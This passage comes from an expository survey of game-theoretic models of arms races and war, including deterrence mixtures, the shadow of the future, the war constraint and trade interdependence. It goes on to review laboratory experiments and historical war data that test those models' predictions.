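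Jackson and Morelli constructed a case of permanent peace at a fixed level of arms, but it requires war and peace at that level to be worth exactly the same. Otherwise the outcome depends on how destructive war is. If war is ruinous, nobody attacks. If it does very little damage, even evenly matched countries fight to avoid future spending on arms. Between these extremes, there is some chance of war in every period, though peace may last a long time first.

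In this middle range the countries choose their arms levels at random, and Jackson and Morelli prove that the mixture always contains three types of choice. A dove arms lightly, never attacks and is sometimes attacked. A hawk arms heavily and attacks doves. A deterrent arms at a middle level, more than it needs against a dove but enough to keep a hawk from attacking.

Suppose peace is worth 100 to each country before the cost of arms. War costs each of them 20, and the winner takes everything. A dove spends nothing on arms, a deterrent spends 8 and a hawk 16. A hawk beats a dove four times in five, so if it attacks, the hawk gains 40 on average and the dove loses 80. No other pairing gives either side good enough odds to attack.

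If both countries were doves, either would gain by becoming a hawk. If both were hawks, either could save 8 by becoming a deterrent. If both were deterrents, either could save another 8 by becoming a dove. The only equilibrium is a random mixture. The table shows this mixture and the one that results if hawks become better at beating doves.

| Hawk's chance of beating a dove | Doves | Deterrents | Hawks | Chance of war per period | Average spending on arms |
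|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 4.0% | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 79% | 8% | 2.1% | 7.6 |

A greater military advantage makes war rarer because being a dove becomes more dangerous, so countries choose the middle level more often and hawks find fewer victims. Cheaper arms have a similar effect. If the deterrent cost 4 and the hawk 8 in the first row, the chance of war would fall to 1%.

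Having fewer wars does not make the countries in the table better off. In both rows, each country loses an average of 8 to arms and war combined, because it spends on arms what it saves on fighting. Jackson and Morelli find that the overall effect on welfare can be positive or negative.

This is almost the opposite of Hirshleifer's result that coexistence breaks down when fighting becomes too decisive. Unlike Hirshleifer's rivals, who always fight, Jackson and Morelli's countries can deter an attack by arming in time.

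Jackson and Morelli also gave the countries some chance of signing a binding agreement after they arm. A higher chance makes peace more likely overall, but it widens the differences in arms between countries and produces more disputes between hawks and doves. They found all three trends in war records from 1816 to 2000. Since so much else changed over that period, the match only weakly supports the model.

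Peace is no more secure if countries cannot see each other's weapons. Jackson and Morelli report that Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori reached this result by a different route, arguing that if some level of arms guaranteed peace, a country could secretly spend less on weapons and still have peace.

### Why caring about the future can bring war

In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain why two fully informed rivals might fight. A settlement backed by arms avoids the destruction that war would cause today. But it divides only what exists today, and neither side can commit to staying unarmed later. A victory, however, changes the two sides' positions well into the future. In their later survey, Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that war should be expected if at least one side cares enough about the future.

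Suppose two equal rivals together produce 100 units in every period and use half of it for arms. If they settle, they divide the remaining 50 units and receive 25 each per period. If they fight, 60% of those 50 units survive, and the winner takes all 30. From then on, the winner has the full 100 units each period and needs no arms, while the loser has nothing. Each side has an even chance of winning, so it expects 15 units in the period of the war and 50 in every later one.

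By going to war, each side therefore loses 10 units once and gains 25 in every later period. With a discount factor δ, these later gains are worth 25δ/(1 − δ) today. War is better for each side if this is more than 10, which means δ is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Discount factor | Value of settling in every period | Value of fighting once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.8 | 20.6 |
| 2/7 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 65 |
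| 0.9 | 250 | 465 |

Impatient rivals settle because they give most weight to the 10 units they would lose now by going to war. Patient rivals give more weight to the arms spending that a settlement would require in every future period, and they fight to avoid it. This goes against the usual reasoning about repeated dealings, in which people who value the future cooperate because they fear losing the benefits of cooperation. Researchers have since tested the prediction that patience leads to war in the laboratory.

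The threshold of 2/7 depends on the numbers assumed. If arms took only a tenth of output, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.78 for war to be better than peace. If arms took half but war permanently reduced output to 60 units, the discount factor would have to exceed two thirds.

The assumption that victory removes the rival matters just as much. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without total military victory for either side. If only the other 37 count as removing the rival, a war has a 36% chance of doing so. If the two sides go back to arming and settling after any other war, the threshold in the illustration rises from 0.29 to 0.53.

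Leventoğlu and Slantchev ask how a war that leaves both sides standing can solve a commitment problem. They model war as a series of battles, each of which destroys resources, with a chance to negotiate between them. As the destruction mounts, both sides have less to gain from fighting on. At some point they can agree on a division that neither wants to break, often when both are close to exhaustion and have lost more than the prize was worth. The possibility of such a settlement can undermine peace at the start, because both sides will want to stop as soon as they can, so neither can credibly threaten to answer a surprise attack with a long war.

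### How far rivals can limit their arms

Both sides in the illustration would be much better off if they each kept their 50 units and built no arms. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, studied how close two states can come to this. In each period, the states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms can deter an attack or take territory, and they also influence how the states settle a range of other disputes. Both states gain from restraining this competition, but the temptation to attack limits how far they can do so. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

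Arms that deter a rival also make peace less valuable to the state that maintains them, which raises the amount of arms needed to keep the peace. In the earlier example with 50 units each, 1.7 units of arms on each side would be enough if they cost nothing to maintain. Maintaining 1.7 units makes attack more tempting, so each state needs 2.4. Maintaining 2.4 raises the requirement to 2.7, and it eventually settles at 3. If war destroyed 20% of the resources instead of 30%, the requirement would rise from 3.5 to 5.7 to 7.5 and never settle.

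Fearon contrasts this with the security dilemma, a standard explanation of arms races in which states arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions, even though they want only to keep what they have. In Fearon's model the waste remains without that uncertainty, so reassurance alone would not remove it. An agreement to go below 3 units in the example would fail even if each state knew exactly what the other wanted. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* extends this model and finds that welfare can rise as offence gains the advantage.

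The constraint may be looser if weapons last. In an earlier draft, Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), arms accumulate from one period to the next. Two equal states may build up their arms until a sudden effort in a single period no longer gives either enough of an advantage to justify an attack. At m = 1, if both states have 5 units of arms and one adds 10, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If both have 100 units, the same addition raises its chance only to 0.52. Large stocks can therefore be safer than small ones, though the states have to pay for them first.

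### A strong side that prefers to fight

So far the cost of future arms has been the reason to fight. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, find that a much stronger side may prefer war even in a single round. In their model, two sides disputing a prize each first make an up-front investment, such as buying equipment or training officers. If they fight, each also pays for the fighting itself. If they bargain, they avoid this second cost and split the saving equally.

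The table gives each side's expected gain from a prize of 100 when both face the same costs and one side has weapon skill λ. A side's total effort is the square root of its up-front investment multiplied by its spending on the fighting.

| Weapon skill λ | Stronger side, bargaining | Stronger side, fighting | Weaker side, bargaining | Weaker side, fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
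| 2 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 22.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 15.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 83.4 | 12.0 | Less than 0.1 |

The stronger side prefers to fight once λ is above about 2.3. At λ = 3, if both sides expect to bargain, each invests 9.4 and the stronger side gets 75% of the prize. The investment is worthwhile for the weaker side because it improves its terms and no fighting will follow. If both expect to fight, the weaker side has little hope of winning and invests only 0.9, while the stronger side invests 8.1. Each then spends 9 on the fighting, and the stronger side wins with probability 0.9. Its share from bargaining is therefore smaller than its probability of winning a war, and this kind of mismatch leads to war in Powell's bargaining model.

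Very unequal sides can even do better in total by fighting, because the weaker one hardly arms. The result also depends on who controls the bargaining. If the weaker side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the stronger side almost always prefers to fight.

Schaller and Skaperdas say their explanation does not depend on long-term commitment problems, but it does require the stronger side to commit to war before anyone invests. At λ = 3, once the two sides have prepared for war, each could still save 9 by dividing the prize 90 to 10 without a fight. Unless the stronger side can commit to refusing that deal, the weaker side has reason to prepare for bargaining rather than war.

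Schaller and Skaperdas note that every country the United States has fought since it invaded Grenada in 1983 was far weaker militarily. That pattern fits their model, but it also fits any theory in which states prefer wars they are likely to win. They conclude that in labour disputes, litigation and lobbying, where governments partly determine the balance of power, rules that keep the sides evenly matched should make settlements more likely.

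### Trade between rivals

Economists and political scientists have long argued that the risk of losing trade in a war makes trading partners more peaceful. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, examine this argument for partners that also have to arm.

Two countries interact over two periods. In each period, they put some of their resources into arms and the rest into a disputed pool. They can divide the pool in proportion to their arms, and then each makes a different good and they trade. Alternatively, either country can start a war with m = 1, which destroys part of the pool and ends trade for both periods. The winner takes what is left of the pool, and in the second period it also has all the surviving resources and does not have to arm.

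Two countries gain a lot from trade when their goods are poor substitutes, and these gains keep the peace. Even if war destroyed nothing and the countries valued the second period as much as the first, peace would hold at any division of resources as long as the elasticity of substitution was below about 2.6. Without any gains from trade, war would have to destroy at least 40% of the resources for peace to hold at any division.

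The division of resources matters if war destroys less and the goods are closer substitutes. The table gives each country's average per period when the countries together own 100 units, war destroys a tenth, both periods count equally and the elasticity is 5. In the table, an attacker arms for war while its rival expects to settle.

| Countries own | Total arms if they settle | Richer country, settling | Richer country, attacking | Poorer country, settling | Poorer country, attacking |
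|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 44 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 |
| 90 and 10 | 29 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 31.3 | 26.5 |
| 95 and 5 | 20 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 27.2 | 20.3 |

Two equal countries cannot keep the peace here, even though each would end up with only 22.5 after a war for which both had armed. Peace holds only if the poorer country has less than about 7% of their combined resources, so that the richer one has more than 13 times as much. Without trade, the limit would be about 2%. With an elasticity of 3, peace would hold however the resources were divided.

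In the one-period model of Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), inequality endangers peace because a poor country risks little by going to war and could gain much. Peace requires no arms in that model, so winning a war brings no later savings on arms.

In the trade model, the countries divide the pool by strength. A country that owns 5 units spends them all on arms while its rival spends 15, so it receives a quarter of the pool. It has more to lose from war than its own resources suggest, and it benefits most from trade because it gains access to its large rival's good. The richer country, or either of two equals, may start a war to end its spending on arms. That spending is highest between equals, who push each other to 44 units in the first row of the table. When the rival is tiny, the richer country spends 15 units a period on arms, and ending that spending is not worth the damage and lost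 trade that war would bring.

An unarmed peace still requires the two countries to own fairly equal amounts. An armed country could claim the whole pool from an unarmed rival, but the rival would then have nothing to trade. Both stay unarmed only if each gains more from trading than from owning everything, which requires an elasticity of 2 or less. At exactly 2, they must own equal amounts.

Like Garfinkel and Skaperdas's argument, the trade model assumes that a defeated country never recovers. Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Peace would hold more often if the loser could rebel, because the winner would have to keep spending to maintain order, and less often if the winner's advantage lasted for many periods instead of two.

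Peace is also harder to sustain if an attacker can go on trading with a neutral country, because it then loses less by going to war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos therefore suggest that a neutral country can help keep two rivals at peace by threatening to stop trading with whichever one attacks.

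## What experiments and war records show

Many quantities in the models, such as the decisiveness of a war or the fraction of goods that is safe from capture, are hard to measure for real countries. Experimenters can set these quantities exactly in a laboratory, pay subjects according to the model and see what they choose. The subjects are usually university students who earn the equivalent of about $25 to $35 in an hour or two, so the stakes are small. Records of actual wars cover decisions with much higher stakes, but researchers can't control the conditions.

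### Do longer horizons bring more fighting?

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested the prediction that rivals who expect a long future are more likely to fight. The 72 subjects, from a California university, played in pairs for 100 points per round, and each paid 30 points for arms. If both chose to settle, they split the prize and each kept 20 points after paying for arms. If either chose to fight, 30 of the 100 points were lost and a random draw gave the rest to one of them. From then on, the winner received 100 points in every round without paying for arms, and the loser received nothing. After each round, the match continued with a probability known to both players, which served as the discount factor.

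| Chance of another round | Points expected from settling | Points expected from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

In theory, fighting is the better choice once the chance of another round is above one third. Subjects fought much more often above that point than in one-round matches. But the experiment tested no chances between 0 and 0.5, so it supports the direction of the effect but not the exact threshold. When the chance was 0.75, subjects still chose to settle a third of the time, although fighting was worth nearly twice as much. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some subjects disliked the risk.

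The order of play also mattered. When the horizon grew longer during a session, subjects chose to fight 51% of the time at 0.5 and 73% at 0.75. When it grew shorter, they chose to fight 59% of the time at 0.5 and 57% at 0.75.

The experiment leaves out the part of the theory in which rivals choose their arms. The 30 points were a fixed fee, each subject made one choice per match, and a single defeat removed the loser permanently. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to the incentive to fight for future savings, but not that real rivals face that incentive. Destruction was also fixed, whereas in the model of *The Costs of Conflict*, cooperation is more likely if destruction depends on how heavily the two sides are armed.

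Tingley found a similar effect with a different cause, in an experiment without arms spending. When one player's bargaining strength was going to fall, a greater chance of continued interaction made war more likely, because that player could not trust the rival to be generous later.

An experiment by Villeval and co-authors is hard to explain with a theory based only on saved arms costs. Players could keep the status quo or challenge a rival while their economic prospects declined, stayed constant or improved. They fought most when prospects were declining and least when prospects were improving. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the direction of prospects should make no difference. A fight gives each side an even chance of winning all the later prizes, and a settlement gives each side half of them. These are worth the same on average, so the two options differ only in arms costs. Villeval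 and co-authors explain their result by psychological costs and reciprocity.

### Does equal strength help rivals settle?

In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) let pairs of subjects flip a coin for a prize of 100 instead of fighting for it. If either refused, both spent money on a contest with m = 1, in which one side had greater weapon skill λ. As in Konrad and Morath's model, a side that wins with probability p expects to gain p² of the prize from fighting. The coin flip is worth half the prize, so the stronger side should accept it only if its chance of winning a fight is at most 0.71, which corresponds to a λ of at most about 2.4.

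The experiment had 180 subjects and 30 rounds, and 88 of the subjects could use the coin.

| Weapon skill λ of the stronger side | It expects from fighting | Predicted conflict | Observed conflict | Stronger side chose to fight | Weaker side chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 36 | 0% | 40% | 33% | 13% |
| 4 | 64 | 100% | 63% | 60% | 6% |

Conflict was more common between unequal rivals, as predicted, and the stronger side usually started it. But the gap in conflict rates was much smaller than in theory. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that when the predicted rates are 0% and 100%, any mistake moves the observed rate towards the middle. They add that the stronger side had only 14 points at stake in its choice.

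Overspending probably reduced the temptation to fight. In the sessions without a coin, subjects with a λ of 4 spent 21 on average and their rivals spent 24, while the theory predicted 16 each. The stronger side then earned 55 instead of 64, only 5 more than a coin flip would have given it. Overspending cannot explain the 40% conflict rate at λ = 1.5, because it makes a fight there even less attractive.

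A coin flip offers both players equal terms, however unequal they are. Powell's model, in which peace depends on whether shares of goods match shares of strength, suggests that this mismatch causes the trouble rather than the inequality itself. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) separated the effects of mismatch and inequality. Its 288 subjects in Munich played 30 rounds for a prize of 549 points, with a new partner in each round. Pairs that failed to agree fought a contest with m = 1 in which effort cost one side less. The difference in costs corresponds to a weapon skill of 1.25 or 3.5.

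In some sessions the computer proposed a division in proportion to the players' chances of winning, and both had to accept it. In others, each player named a share, and a contest followed if the two demands added up to more than the prize. The table gives the percentage of pairs that fought.

| How the players bargained | Stronger side's λ is 1.25 | Stronger side's λ is 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal from outside, in proportion to strength | 33.6% | 35.9% |
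| Players' own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| Own demands, with a suggested division on the screen | 32.0% | 51.2% |

Inequality made no significant difference when the proposal came from outside, but it doubled the conflict rate when players made their own demands. Nearly equal players could fall back on an equal split, which 67% of them asked for and 46% of pairs achieved. Among very unequal players, 13% asked for half and fewer than 1% of pairs achieved it. The suggested division in the last row did not replace the equal split as a common reference point.

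Unequal players also had trouble settling because agreements offered the stronger player so little. On average, the stronger player received 312 points when a pair agreed and 319 when they fought. The weaker player received 178 points in an agreement and 3 in a fight, so the whole gain from peace went to the weaker player.

Herbst and colleagues then proposed divisions that did not fit the players' strengths. Players with a λ of 3.5 refused 45% of the time when offered the 305 points meant for a player with a λ of 1.25. This was sensible, because a contest was worth 332 points to them in theory. But when two players were nearly equal, the weaker one refused 62% of the time when offered 122 points, although a contest was worth only 108. Even when proposals were exactly proportional to strength, about a third of the weaker players refused.

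Many subjects therefore wanted more than a fight was worth to them. Herbst and colleagues think the subjects cared about doing better than their partners, which a player with the smaller share could do only by fighting. Konrad and Morath, who ran this experiment with Herbst, also have a theory of war in which rulers care about relative wealth. The experiment supports their assumption about motives in individuals, but not their claim that governments acquire such motives by copying successful rivals.

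The evidence for Powell's model is mixed. When shares matched strength, a third of pairs still fought, but inequality had no effect. A mismatch led the disadvantaged player to refuse more often. The subjects knew each other's costs and could rely on the agreement, whereas Powell's states do not know each other's costs of war.

### Arms, deterrence and groups

The experiments on settlement gave each player a fixed strength, but in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998), 279 subjects in 24 sessions divided their resources between production and fighting. The experiment tested the paradox of power, in which poorer contenders gain on richer ones, and the results supported it. The underlying model treats resources as secure, so the experiment does not test Hirshleifer's prediction that coexistence breaks down once the decisiveness parameter m is above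 1. Testing that would require letting players use captured resources in the next fight.

In Abbink's (2019) deterrence experiment, players bought weapons over several rounds, and the one with more could pay to strike the other, which destroyed nearly all of the victim's earning power and its ability to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Hiding the weapons also helped, contrary to Meirowitz and Sartori's theoretical argument. Trade that benefited both players made an attack less likely but did not always prevent an arms race, which fits Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, in which trading rivals still have to arm.

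Whether the sides are individuals or groups also matters. In *Do groups fight more?* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023), subjects chose between a contest and a safe alternative, either alone or with a partner. They chose conflict more often when they would fight in a group, even though the expected money from fighting was the same in every case. Experiments that match one individual against another may therefore understate how often groups would choose to fight. In Hausken's model, members of a group fight less hard because each leaves the effort to others. Both effects can hold, since the experiment concerns the decision to fight and the model concerns how much effort each member then makes.

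### How decisive are real battles?

In most of the models, whether m is above or below 1 determines which side has a reason to attack. In principle, battle records can reveal it. Under the ratio form, the odds that side 1 wins are λ × (e1/e2)^m, so

log(odds) = log λ + m × log(e1/e2).

A researcher can collect battles, use troop numbers as efforts and find the slope that best fits who won.

Jia et al. (2013) describe this literature as small compared with the theory. They mention the economist Sung-Ha Hwang, who used troop numbers in this way. Hwang devised a general formula that includes both the ratio form and the difference form as special cases, and found that the ratio form fitted seventeenth-century European battles. The main collection of Second World War battles gives only the ratio of the two sides' strength. The difference form needs the gap between them, so those records are little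 help in deciding which form is right.

*On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) gives a rough idea of the size of m. It covers battles since 1600 in a database compiled by military historians. The average attacker had 2.2 times as many troops as the defender. Raising that ratio to 3.2 increased the attacker's chance of success by about 5 percentage points, while better leadership increased it by 45 points and better morale by 27. Under the ratio form, the effect of troop numbers corresponds to an m of about 0.5, provided that the attacker's chance was between 30% and 70%.

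There is good reason to doubt that value, which would put battles in the range where poorer sides gain from attacking. The historians who rated leadership and morale already knew who had won. If they tended to credit the winner with better leaders, their ratings would capture some of the effect of numbers, and the estimate of m would be too low.

Commanders also choose how many troops to send, which can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose m is really 1. On open ground, attackers match the defenders' numbers and win half of their battles. Against a fortress that doubles the defenders' strength, they bring twice as many troops and again win half. An estimate based only on troop numbers would put m at 0, because doubling the ratio did not change how often attackers won.

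The bias can run the other way if the course of the fighting affects how much each side commits. An army that sees no hope of winning may withdraw, and the records would then show a loser with few troops, which exaggerates m. A side that is well ahead may instead ease off, which makes m look too low. Jia et al. recommend dropping the cases in which this feedback is likely. In a study of professional basketball, Jia left out every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and every game after March 31, when some teams already knew their final standing.

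Jia et al. also recommend instrumental variables, which affect the result only by changing one side's effort. Economists have used rainfall as an instrument in studies of civil war. Such variables are harder to find for battles, because rain that delays reinforcements also makes the battlefield muddy, which can affect the result directly.

The models describe whole wars, so even an accurate m for battles would be the wrong one to use in them. At m = 0.5, a side with twice its rival's forces wins 59% of battles. If winning a war means winning most of nine such battles, the stronger side wins 70% of wars. A single contest with m = 1.24 would give the same odds. Repeated fighting averages out luck, so battles could favour the poorer side while wars favour the richer one. This example assumes that battles are independent and the ratio of forces stays the same. If early victories bring in new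 resources, as in Hirshleifer's model, the war would be more decisive still.

### Power ratios and the outbreak of war

Statistical studies of war have mostly addressed a simpler question, whether states of equal or unequal power fight more often. Early evidence suggested that parity is dangerous. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler examined 20 cases of rivalry between leading powers since the late nineteenth century, using national output to measure power. In ten cases the weaker state had caught up and was overtaking the stronger, and five of these led to war. None of the other ten did, including six in which the two states were about equal but neither was overtaking, which suggests that parity alone was not enough to cause war.

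Twenty cases are very few, but Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) covered all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and also found war less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger. Other factors mattered more, above all whether the two states were neighbours.

Jackson and Morelli's model can produce this pattern when m is above 1, because a very poor rival is not worth the cost of a war. But peace between very unequal states has simpler explanations. The weaker one may give in without a fight, as Organski argued, or the two may have little to fight over.

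Beviá and Corchón's model seems to predict the opposite, because at m = 1 the poorer side attacks when it is far behind. But it also predicts that transfers prevent most of these wars, so peace between a great power and a small neighbour is consistent with it. To test the model, a researcher would have to know which pairs made transfers and how large they were.

The results of these studies also depend on how they measure power. The standard measure combines six figures: military spending, troops, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. Each state's score is its average share of the world totals, and the capability ratio is one state's score divided by the sum of both scores. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts who wins military disputes barely better than guessing. They then trained machine-learning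 models on the same six figures, and the resulting score predicted outcomes about ten times as well.

Military and economic resources therefore help predict who will win, but a simple ratio of totals loses most of that information. One possible reason is that rivals do not commit everything they have to the fight. In Beviá and Corchón's model, a rich side holds much of its wealth back, so its share of resources overstates its chance of winning. Governments also choose which disputes to enter and when to back down, and most disputes end without a winner. Both facts would weaken the link between resources and victory even if the ratio form were exactly right.

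With the better score, Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study of how power and the division of benefits together affect conflict. They found conflict most likely when the state that received less had much more power, which Powell's model predicts and which agrees with Herrera and colleagues' evidence on neighbouring countries. The older findings about parity are also in doubt, because they relied on a measure that predicts the winner too poorly to show reliably whether two states were evenly matched.

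### Which cut-offs have been tested

The experiments and war records support several of the models' predictions about the direction of effects, but there is much less evidence about the exact points at which the models predict peace will fail.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rivals fight when the chance of a further round is above 1/3 | Tested at 0, 0.5 and 0.75, with more fighting at the higher two |
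| A stronger side refuses a coin flip when λ is above 2.4 | Tested at 1.5 and 4, with more conflict at 4 |
| Peace holds when shares match strength | Matching removed the effect of inequality, but a third of pairs still fought |
| Coexistence fails when m is above 1 (Hirshleifer) | No direct test in these experiments |
| The poorer side attacks when its share is below k/(1 + k)² (Beviá and Corchón) | No direct test |
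| Each side needs a minimum share for an unarmed peace (Garfinkel and Syropoulos) | No direct test |
| Neither side arms when weapons are weak enough (Skaperdas) | No direct test |

Beviá and Corchón's threshold would be fairly easy to test. An experimenter could give two players 85 and 15 units, set k at 0.5 and let either declare war, then repeat the game with shares on both sides of the predicted cut-off of 22%. Players would also need to be able to transfer resources that the giver could win back in a war.

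Overspending could change this result. In theory, war is worth 19.9 to the poorer player in this example, more than the 15 it already has. If the richer player overspent by 40%, about as much as subjects did in the unequal contests without a coin, war would be worth only 13.7, and the poorer player would do better to stay at peace. Sheremeta's review of 30 contest experiments found overspending in 28 of them, so the share at which poorer players start to attack may well be lower in practice than the formula predicts.
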